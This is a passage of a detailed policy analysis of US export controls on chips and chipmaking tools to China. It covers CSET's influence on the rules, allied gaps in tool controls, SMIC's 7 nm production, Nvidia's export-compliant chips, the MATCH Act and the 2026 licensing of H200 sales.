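3. Of the 323, 24 explicitly asked for AI chips. Besides GPUs, the researchers counted chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture (FPGAs) and chips designed for a single task (ASICs).

The 24 contracts covered 97 individual chips, nearly all designed by Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi. The researchers looked for orders of AI chips designed by Huawei and other Chinese companies and found none.

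Seven Chinese intermediaries won the contracts, and none was on the Entity List or the separate US list of military end-users. One, Sitonholy, appeared to be an official Nvidia distribution partner. Another, Beijing Hengsheng, looked like a front company because dozens of other Beijing technology consultancies shared its email addresses.

According to CSET's one-page summary, the suppliers probably didn't need an export licence from any government for any of the 97 chips. Most were GPUs, which were not controlled at the time. The US rule on military buyers also did not apply to chips shipped from foreign factories, as the researchers explained in a passage that CSET reposted from the news site FedScoop.

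This is good evidence of a gap in the law, but not of how many chips the PLA had. The records cover less than a year, and the researchers could not see about 2,000 classified contracts that the PLA awarded in the same period. They also could not confirm that any of the chips arrived. Even if all 97 were GPUs, they would fill only about a dozen servers.

Costello's later study, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), used a larger sample of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and identified 374 companies in the supply network. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and academies asked for specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of the requests were for the A100 or A800. This supports the finding about intermediaries, but these records also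 do not show whether restricted chips reached the military.

Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the United States should define controls by a chip's technical features instead of relying on lists of buyers. A supplier can change its name more easily than it can change a chip's performance. Defense One quoted their warning that AI chips in transit have no easily observable signature, so inspectors cannot count on finding them once a supplier has bought them. The 3A090 entry, which defines chips by their speed and links, is the kind of control they proposed.

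However, the researchers did not propose a presumption of denial for all of China. Under one option, the Commerce Department would identify which chips mattered and work with the countries that made them to screen buyers before export. They advised against an embargo on AI chips. China accounted for about 25 percent of global AI chip consumption, so American designers would lose billions of dollars a year, and Taiwan and South Korea would be very hard to persuade. BIS combined the technical test with a licensing policy close to an embargo on the best chips.

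BIS, like the study, reasons that exporters cannot separate military from civilian buyers because of military-civil fusion. But that argument supports country-wide limits only if the benefit of denying the PLA this technology outweighs the harm to civilian trade. Fedasiuk and colleagues thought too much was unknown to say with confidence whether it does.

### Controls before 2022

Washington had been restricting China's access to chips and tools for years before CSET published its plan. The main steps were:

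- February 2015: BIS put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List. It believed that two of their machines, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, supported work on nuclear weapons.
- October 2018: BIS listed Fujian Jinhua.
- May 2019: BIS listed Huawei, followed in June by five organisations that were developing supercomputers.
- 2019: After American pressure, the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's licence to export an EUV scanner to China.
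- October 2019: BIS listed SenseTime, Yitu and other companies involved in surveillance.
- 2020: BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign fabs from making chips for Huawei.
- December 2020: BIS listed SMIC.
- April 2021: BIS listed seven more supercomputing organisations, including the chip designer Phytium.

CSET's first report on chips came out in December 2019, so its hardware research cannot have caused the steps taken up to October of that year. Government actions also influenced CSET's proposals. Khan's 2021 plan used the Huawei rule as proof that the United States could control foreign-made chips, and it built on the Dutch EUV decision. BIS could have been following its own precedent when it used the foreign direct product rule again in 2022.

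Estevez also describes the 2022 controls as a continuation of the first Trump administration's policy. In the Wire China interview, he credits Matt Pottinger, then deputy national security adviser, and his colleagues with stopping the EUV sales. By October 2022, the policy had support in both parties. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Republicans in Congress welcomed the October rules and wanted more.

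### How much CSET caused

The best documented link between CSET and the rules is Khan, the main author of CSET's plan. Khan worked for the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, and as counselor to the Commerce Secretary. A biography from ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, gives Khan's title at the council as director for technology and national security, and IFP's biography adds that the post covered policy on semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. It is unclear from the biographies which provisions Khan proposed or wrote, or whether the White House used the CSET brief as a draft.

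Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, and Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow there, made the same move as Khan, taking technology posts at the White House in 2021. Several former officials told WIRED for *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* that Chhabra's determination and bureaucratic skill were central to getting the chip strategy adopted. They were crediting his work as an official, not CSET's reports.

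In late August 2022, the US government told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. Nikkei Asia's article on the restrictions, which CSET's *U.S. Tightens Chip Export Rules to China, Hitting Nvidia and AMD* links to, mentioned CSET's findings on PLA purchases. Journalists found the study useful, but the coverage doesn't show that officials acted on it. BIS's explanation of the October rules cites the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment and earlier BIS decisions, but no CSET research.

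The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, gave similar advice in its final report in March 2021. It recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a presumption of denial for EUV and immersion scanners, and that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. A reader could therefore have found the main ideas of CSET's tool controls in the commission's report without reading CSET's work. But the report is not a fully independent source, because Matheny was one of the commissioners.

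A change in the government's goal explains more of the rules on finished chips than CSET's research does. In a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rules, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and that this was no longer enough. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Estevez describes the aim in nearly the same words.

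Khan's plan instead aimed to keep China dependent on imported chips. A government that wants the largest possible lead has little reason to sell its best AI chips to Chinese companies, however peaceful their work. Estevez now calls the argument for keeping China dependent on American technology "specious", because Chinese firms learn from their suppliers and then replace them. He was answering the chip industry's version, but the objection also applies to CSET's.

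According to WIRED, Estevez remembers that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while the Commerce Department preferred a narrower approach. The final rules were therefore partly a compromise, and similarities with any one proposal could have come about in several ways.

CSET most plausibly influenced the controls on fabs and toolmakers, where the rules resemble its research in several details and the person who had worked out those details held a relevant post. Even so, the government would probably have tightened its controls on Chinese fabs without CSET, since it had already restricted Fujian Jinhua, Huawei and SMIC. The research is more likely to have affected how officials designed the controls than whether they imposed them. On AI chips, *Silicon Twist* may have strengthened the case against relying on lists of buyers, but CSET had argued against the near-embargo that followed.

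## How the equipment controls worked in practice

In April 2020 Khan and Flynn predicted that strict controls on chipmaking tools would eventually close Chinese-owned fabs at 45 nm and below, ending almost all of China's advanced production. Instead, China's tool imports reached a record in 2025, and SMIC moved from 14 nm chips to 7 nm. But governments never adopted controls as strict as the forecast assumed, so what happened is only a partial test of their prediction.

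### The 2020 forecast

Khan and Flynn used a 2019 industry database of the world's fabs and their monthly wafer capacity. To account for quality, they converted wafers into transistors, which gives newer nodes more weight. They removed all Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nm and below and recalculated the shares. If other countries made up the lost output, as Khan and Flynn expected, the removed fabs had 30 percent of China's wafer capacity but 93 percent of its transistor capacity.

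The data made some fabs look more advanced than they were. Khan and Flynn counted each site's whole output at its smallest node, even if the owner had only planned to introduce that node. They acknowledged that much of SMIC's 14 nm capacity was still aspirational.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the fabs would have closed at all. The forecast depends on the assumption that Chinese engineers could not maintain imported machines for long without foreign help. Khan and Flynn cited the large trade in refurbished tools as a sign that repairs are difficult and expensive, but that trade also shows that old tools can stay useful for a long time. Their other example, Fujian Jinhua, was still equipping its plant when its suppliers left, so it is weak evidence about fabs already in production. The forecast is also hard to refute because it had no date.

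China's share of older chips has grown. McGuire, a former White House official who had worked on the controls, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that China's share of chips at 28 nm and older was 34 percent in 2023 and was projected to reach 47 percent by 2027. The American rules apply to logic fabs only at 16/14 nm and below, so they did not restrict most of this production.

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found limited expansion of China's advanced logic capacity since 2020. It put Chinese companies' share of the world market for such chips in the low single digits. For 2019, Khan and Flynn put the Chinese share of capacity at 16 nm and below at 2.6 percent, including capacity that SMIC had only planned.

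### Dutch, Japanese and American rules

The October 2022 rules restricted American tools but left most Dutch and Japanese ones available. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of advanced tool in July 2023. Late that year, the Dutch government stopped ASML from exporting its three best immersion scanners (the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i) to China.

In October 2023, the US revised its controls to require ASML to get a US licence before supplying two less advanced scanners, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, to certain advanced fabs, such as the SMIC plant with 7 nm lines. Other Chinese fabs could still order them, although the 1980i can also make 7 nm chips.

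Toolmakers had also been supplying blacklisted Chinese fabs through subsidiaries in other countries. In December 2024, BIS closed this gap by extending the foreign direct product rule to any foreign-made tool containing American parts or a chip made with American technology. As McGuire explains, every modern tool contains such a chip. But BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so the rule could stop a shipment from a factory in Malaysia but not from ASML's factory in the Netherlands.

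McGuire credits the rule with a fall in American toolmakers' sales to restricted fabs over the next three months. This is weak evidence that the rule worked, because the House Select Committee found that ASML and Tokyo Electron also sold less to restricted Chinese companies in early 2025, even though the rule exempted what they exported from their home countries. The committee could not tell whether the fall would last.

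### What the allies still allowed

By November 2025 the three governments had similar lists of tools that no Chinese fab could buy. Their treatment of everything else differed widely, as McGuire describes:

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools not on the country-wide list, for advanced Chinese fabs | Blocks all of them | Restrict only certain tools |
| Servicing at those fabs | Bars its citizens and companies from doing it | Largely allow it |
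| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Blocks sales to most of them | Allow most sales |

The country-wide lists also left out some immersion scanners, which only Dutch and Japanese companies made at the time. McGuire considers servicing just as important and thinks China probably could not keep its scanners running without ASML. Allied engineers were still working inside SMIC and Huawei fabs. Components matter because toolmakers often design machines to accept parts from several suppliers, so a Chinese toolmaker that loses an American supplier can turn to a Japanese one.

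McGuire wants tougher controls and has reason to stress the gaps, but the committee's figures, which come from the toolmakers, support his main point. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to Chinese companies already on a US restriction list, while American firms' sales to such companies fell by more than half.

Chinese companies could also buy equipment through affiliates that Washington had not listed. McGuire cites new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin as examples. SMIC describes them as 28 nm plants, but McGuire says they are working on much more advanced chips. Some unlisted Huawei fabs are across the street from listed ones.

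Lam Research's sales show how buyers can change faster than Washington updates its lists. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the companies listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. New buyers had more than made up for the lost sales before Washington listed them. The committee does not accuse Lam of breaking the law.

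BIS tried to address this in September 2025 with a rule that automatically covered any company at least half owned by a listed one, but suspended it that November during a trade truce with China. Even if it were in force, the rule would not cover companies that cooperate without owning each other.

### Record purchases of tools

The five leading toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron) sold $38 billion of products and services to China in their 2024 financial years, 66 percent more than in 2022. Those sales made up 39 percent of their revenue.

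Imports kept growing, though more slowly. Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) used Chinese customs data to put the 2025 total at $51.1 billion, up 4 percent. Lithography was the largest category. The total covers all foreign suppliers but excludes services, so it is not directly comparable with the $38 billion.

Only 9 percent of the imports, about $4.6 billion, came from the United States, down from 23 percent in 2016. Yet the three American toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of tools to China in 2024. Even allowing for the different years, American companies must have been shipping most of these tools from factories abroad. Customs figures therefore greatly understate how much China still relies on American firms.

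High imports alone do not show that the controls failed, since CSET's plan with a 16 nm threshold would also have allowed most sales to older fabs. Purchases of immersion scanners are a more serious problem, because fabs can use them to make advanced chips too.

China bought 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Its share of the immersion scanners that ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. Once the Dutch rules took effect, Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero, while orders for the 1980i nearly tripled.

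Some of this demand came from ordinary expansion, but buyers had good reason to stock up before the next round of controls. The advance notice that CSET counted on to reduce toolmakers' losses would also have given Chinese fabs time to buy.

### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV

An immersion scanner can print lines no closer than about 72 nm apart, measured centre to centre. The finest wires in a 7 nm chip are about 40 nm apart. A fab can make wires this close together by printing every second line, etching the pattern, coating the wafer again and printing the remaining lines in the gaps. The two sets of lines have to line up within a few nanometres.

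Another method avoids most of that alignment problem. The fab prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Each line leaves two walls of film, which act as the pattern for the next etch. This halves the spacing from 72 to 36 nm, and repeating it reduces the spacing to 18 nm. The method produces only regular parallel lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them wherever the circuit requires a break. The method also requires more deposition and etching, which makes American controls on the tools for those steps more important.

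Even small losses at each extra step add up. In a hypothetical process where 30 extra steps each ruin 1 percent of the chips, only 74 percent survive (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). If those steps also make the wafer 30 percent more expensive, each working chip costs about 1.8 times as much (1.3 / 0.74). The House Select Committee says that Chinese fabs appear to make 7 nm chips at much lower efficiency and yield, but gives no figures.

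SMIC publishes neither its 7 nm capacity nor its yield, but estimates of Huawei's AI chip production give a rough idea of how many wafers those chips require. The highest estimate in the committee's report is 800,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025, each with two large processor dies. In CSET's cost model, a wafer yields 71 dies of roughly that size. At half that yield, 800,000 Ascends would need fewer than 4,000 wafers a month, and at a tenth of it, about 19,000. SMIC's total capacity is harder to infer, because it also makes phone processors at 7 nm and Huawei has used stockpiled foreign parts.

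The same scanners can make chips somewhat more advanced than 7 nm. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights found that SMIC had made Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor with a new process, N+3. N+3 packs transistors more densely than SMIC's 7 nm process but less densely than TSMC's 5 nm process. The finding qualifies McGuire's statement a month earlier that China could not make anything better than 7 nm at scale, though one phone processor is little evidence of volume or yield.

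### Which of CSET's assumptions failed

CSET's plan included ways to proceed if the Dutch did not cooperate. The allies adopted controls within about a year of the American rules, so it may have helped that the United States acted first. But the allies' controls fell well short of the American ones, and Washington then exempted both countries from the rule that could have filled the gaps. In that respect, the government did not follow CSET's advice to apply a control jointly or not at all.

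It is less clear whether full agreement was ever possible. China accounted for as much as 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36 percent of ASML's in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). No government adopted CSET's proposal to compensate toolmakers, so we don't know if it would have persuaded the allies.

CSET also thought that tools were too large and delicate to move from an older fab to an advanced one. McGuire and the committee both warn that companies could do this, but neither documents a case in which a company moved a scanner. Even if CSET was right, the difficulty of moving tools may offer little protection, because a fab can buy scanners for 28 nm chips and later use them for 7 nm chips in the same building. The toolmaker's engineers see the plant when they install the machine, but they may not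 know what the plant will produce two years later.

CSET suggested refusing licences to any owner of an advanced fab, but BIS did not adopt the suggestion. Such a rule would have covered SMIC's supposed 28 nm plants, but not a formally separate company working with Huawei. The weakness here was therefore in CSET's plan as well as in how the government applied it.

The expectation that advanced capacity would shrink is the hardest to judge. ASML kept servicing its machines, so Khan and Flynn's scenario never arose for scanners, but American firms stopped all maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs after October 2022. Three years later those fabs were still running and, according to McGuire, expanding. Chinese engineers must have kept many of the American tools working or replaced them with other machines. This suggests that Khan and Flynn overestimated how quickly a fab would decline, at least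 when it can still buy from Japan and the Netherlands.

McGuire argues that the controls have nevertheless widened the gap, from two generations of chips in 2019 to three in 2025. But Khan and Flynn already put China about three generations behind in April 2020, and by that estimate the gap has not changed. China might have narrowed it without the controls, since SMIC was advancing quickly, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

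### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a bill that would close most of the gaps. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which Senator Pete Ricketts and three colleagues from both parties introduced in April, would ban sales of all immersion scanners to China. Chinese fabs need these scanners for everything from 45 nm down to 7 nm, so the ban would largely restore the 45 nm threshold that Khan and Flynn proposed in 2020. Officials would also no longer have to guess which node a buyer planned to use the scanners for.

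For other tools, the bill uses a test close to Khan's rule of controlling only what China cannot make. Officials would restrict a tool unless China and the other countries of concern could meet 75 percent of their own demand with machines as good as the market leader's. But the test applies on the day the bill becomes law, so a tool could stay restricted after Chinese firms had caught up.

The bill would also cut off every facility owned by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese toolmaker, along with their affiliates and joint-venture partners. It would spare existing foreign-owned fabs in China, much as CSET had suggested. A House version also included a blanket ban on tools that etch at very low temperatures, but an amendment later removed the ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

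Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and officials could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. If the allies missed it, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. If the bill became law in late December 2026, the deadline would fall in May 2027, or August with the extension. Chinese fabs could use those months to order more scanners, so the bill requires officials who seek an extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

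*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on finished chips to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress was trying to hold the final vote before its year-end recess, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The MATCH Act had not become law by 5 December.

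European governments object to the threat behind the deadline. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export controls through discussion, and the Dutch government called the bill an unacceptable extension of American jurisdiction. JP Morgan estimates that the bill could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent.

Negotiators have already softened the bill's servicing provision. As introduced, the bill required officials to refuse licences for servicing at the facilities it covers. Faisal reports that under the negotiated version, ASML could service restricted tools in China if it got American permission. The effect would then depend on how BIS judged the applications. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22.

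## Which finished chips China may buy

As of December 2026, a Chinese company that wants Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU from 2024, needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments. The United States has licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s and similar chips, but China has let in far fewer. The United States still doesn't allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China. It has changed its limit several times since October 2022, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under it.

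### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rules did not cover chips with links slower than 600 gigabytes a second, however fast they calculated. The A800 is an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 is an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400.

The table uses Nvidia's published specifications. The performance score, as defined in the 2022 rules, is speed multiplied by bit length. Density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

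| Chip | Performance score | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H800's slower links lengthened training only mildly. In a 100-day training run on H100s, the chips might spend 20 days exchanging data. If all of that data crossed the slower links, H800s would need 45 days for the exchange, and the run would last 125 days. The real delay is usually smaller, because much of the traffic uses a separate network between servers, and engineers can schedule exchanges while the chips are calculating. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

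### The thresholds of October 2023

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links. It kept the performance score, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density. The new rule restricted every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and every data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. It covered both the A800 and the H800.

The density measure addresses an obvious workaround. If Nvidia divided an H100 into four equal chips, each would score 3,958, and a buyer could link four of them to get the original performance. But each would have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4.

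BIS also created a lower band for data-centre chips. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling China a chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS could then require a licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it fell just outside the band.

Only the 4,800 limit applied to chips for games and workstations. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored about 5,300, so Nvidia disabled about a ninth of the card's processing cores and sold it in China as the RTX 4090 D, which scored about 4,700.

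### Why the H20 was useful

To get the H20 under the export limit, Nvidia cut the H100's calculating speed by 85 percent. The rule did not limit links or memory, so Nvidia restored the links to full speed and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's.

Fast memory matters most for inference, which means running a trained model. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 8 bits. An H20 can read that much 57 times a second and an H100 48 times, so the H20 generates text for a single user about 20 percent faster.

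A chip can serve many users with each read from memory, but it must calculate separately for each one. At the advertised speeds, and ignoring the memory each conversation takes up, the H20 reaches its calculating limit with about 37 users and the H100 with nearly 300. The H20 is therefore good for answering a few users at a time quickly but poor for training, which depends mostly on calculating speed. Reasoning models made the H20 more valuable because they generate so much text.

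### From the H20 to the H200

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, according to the company's securities filing. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The 2023 thresholds had included neither feature, and officials added them in a letter to the company rather than in a published rule. Their stated reason was that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer.

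Officials reversed course within months. Nvidia said in July that they had promised to grant licences, and they granted the first ones in August. In its next quarterly filing, Nvidia wrote that officials expected the government to receive 15 percent or more of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but had published no regulation requiring it.

Nvidia then sold very few H20s. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October.

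That November, Trump ruled out selling the most advanced chips, in an interview quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025). On 8 December he announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP).

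BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that were already on sale in the United States, with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X scores 20,800, by the calculation in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, so BIS seems to have drawn the line around that product. The main conditions are:

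- The exporter may ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- It must certify that the sales will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.
- The buyer must screen customers who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list those based in China, Russia and several other countries.
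- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to pass through the US on their way to China. The US government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan. The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

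The cap on volume is loose. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a CNAS estimate that Nvidia may have sold around two million H200s in the United States, which would allow about a million for China. The condition on foundry capacity could be much stricter, because the H200 uses the same type of high-bandwidth memory as Blackwell chips and similar packaging. That condition's effect depends on how closely BIS checks what exporters certify.

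### Licences without deliveries

BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that exporters had asked to send. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

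All four companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some recipients were added only after BIS had approved their licences. CSET's 2021 plan would probably have counted most of them as civilian buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

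Few of the chips had shipped to China by the summer. Kessler told the same House committee on 14 July, "Very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Commersant's *China to limit access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump export approval* cites Bloomberg reports that in December 2025 Beijing was already preparing to limit access to the H200 and considering up to $70 billion in new support for Chinese chipmakers. In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favour Chinese processors for inference. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences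 followed in August, on terms that kept most of each company's American allowance outside the mainland.

In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. There was demand for more, since dealers in mainland China were asking about three times as much for an H200 server as a year earlier.

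Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200's generation to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. She said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 reported to be in Hong Kong. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of that stock as sales to China, or the reported figure is too high.

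Chinese companies have meanwhile turned to the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker workstation card that complies with the American limits. China's industry ministry asked them in September how many they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). A month later, BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than three million. A threshold on each chip's performance doesn't limit how many they can order. For now, sales are limited by supply, and Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. That would still be at least 150,000 cards.

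Congress may still narrow what BIS can approve. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for certain AI chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Congress could pass two bills on finished chips with the annual defence bill.

### The case for selling

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives the standard argument for allowing sales in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It says that sales to China take revenue away from Chinese chipmakers, fund American research into the next generation of chips, and keep China's leading AI companies reliant on American technology. ITIF opposes the 25 percent fee because it believes the fee would undermine these benefits. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans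 on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) similarly argues that China will develop its own chips more effectively if it can't get American ones.

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the administration also defended the H200 decision as "strategic obsolescence", which means selling China powerful but outdated chips while keeping the best for the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in 12 or 24 months, once Nvidia had better ones, as the Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips* reported. Nvidia is already shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

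This is close to CSET's reasoning in 2021. CSET also wanted Chinese buyers' money to go to foreign chipmakers and valued China's dependence on imports. Like CSET's plan, the January 2026 rule includes checks on who uses the chips remotely. But three of CSET's assumptions fit poorly when the chips are close to the frontier and in short supply.

CSET assumed that imports would replace Chinese chips, but they do so only if Chinese fabs can make more than they can sell. Suppose Chinese companies want the equivalent of three million H200s in a year and domestic fabs can supply 600,000. Imports could then reach 2.4 million before Huawei lost any sales. Up to that point, almost every imported chip would add to China's computing power, though cheaper imports might still force Huawei to lower its prices.

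Because AI chips are scarce, American chipmakers can largely replace lost Chinese customers, though CSET had thought they could not. A TSMC production line that does not make H200s for China can make Blackwell chips for someone else.

Finally, CSET wanted to use China's dependence as leverage. A supplier cannot take back chips it has sold, and developers have typically used a generation of chips to train leading models for about four years. A large sale of powerful chips therefore gives the buyer years in which a cut-off would do limited harm. This matters much less for phone chips, which customers replace constantly in small quantities.

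### Why Khan now opposes such sales

Khan wrote CSET's 2021 plan and later joined the Institute for Progress, where he has co-written two reports against selling advanced AI chips to China. The first, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), opposed sales of the B30A. The second came out in December 2025, just before Trump's announcement on the H200.

It first argues that the H200 was still a good chip. Of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters, 18 then ran mainly on chips of the H200's generation. Khan and colleagues estimated that the H200 delivered about 70 percent as much training performance per dollar as the B300, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip. A Chinese laboratory could therefore match an American training cluster by spending about 50 percent more, and Beijing would probably pay part of the difference.

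Nvidia advertises its Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. Khan and colleagues reduce that figure in three steps:

1. They divide by 2, because Nvidia tested Blackwell with 4-bit numbers and the H200 with 8-bit ones.
2. They divide by 3.5, because the test needed fast links among more than eight chips, which most work does not.
3. They divide by 2.5, because Blackwell chips cost more.

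That leaves an advantage of about 1.7 times. The 3.5 figure is the least certain of these numbers. For work that does need large groups of linked chips, it depends on Chinese engineers being able to connect more than the eight H200s that Nvidia now supports. If they cannot, the advantage is six times. The training estimate also depends on the number format. If American laboratories learn to train with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot calculate with, the H200 would offer only 20 percent of the B300's performance per dollar.

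Khan and colleagues then compared how much AI computing power the United States and China would gain from chips made in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 exports, it would gain only about 1.3 to 6.7 times as much, depending on Chinese demand and on the use of 4-bit numbers.

They also rejected the idea that sales would slow Huawei. They expected Chinese production to reach only 1 to 2 percent of the American level in 2026, so Huawei could sell every chip it made. They also expected Beijing to ensure demand by requiring some buyers to use domestic chips. Huawei did not plan a chip to match the H200 until late 2027.

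The best reply to Khan and colleagues is that if DeepSeek cannot get Nvidia chips, its engineers have to improve the software that runs on Huawei's, which benefits every later customer. They accept that this could happen, but answer that Beijing had already pushed DeepSeek to use Huawei chips, even though this led to a failed training run, and that better software helps little if Huawei cannot make enough chips.

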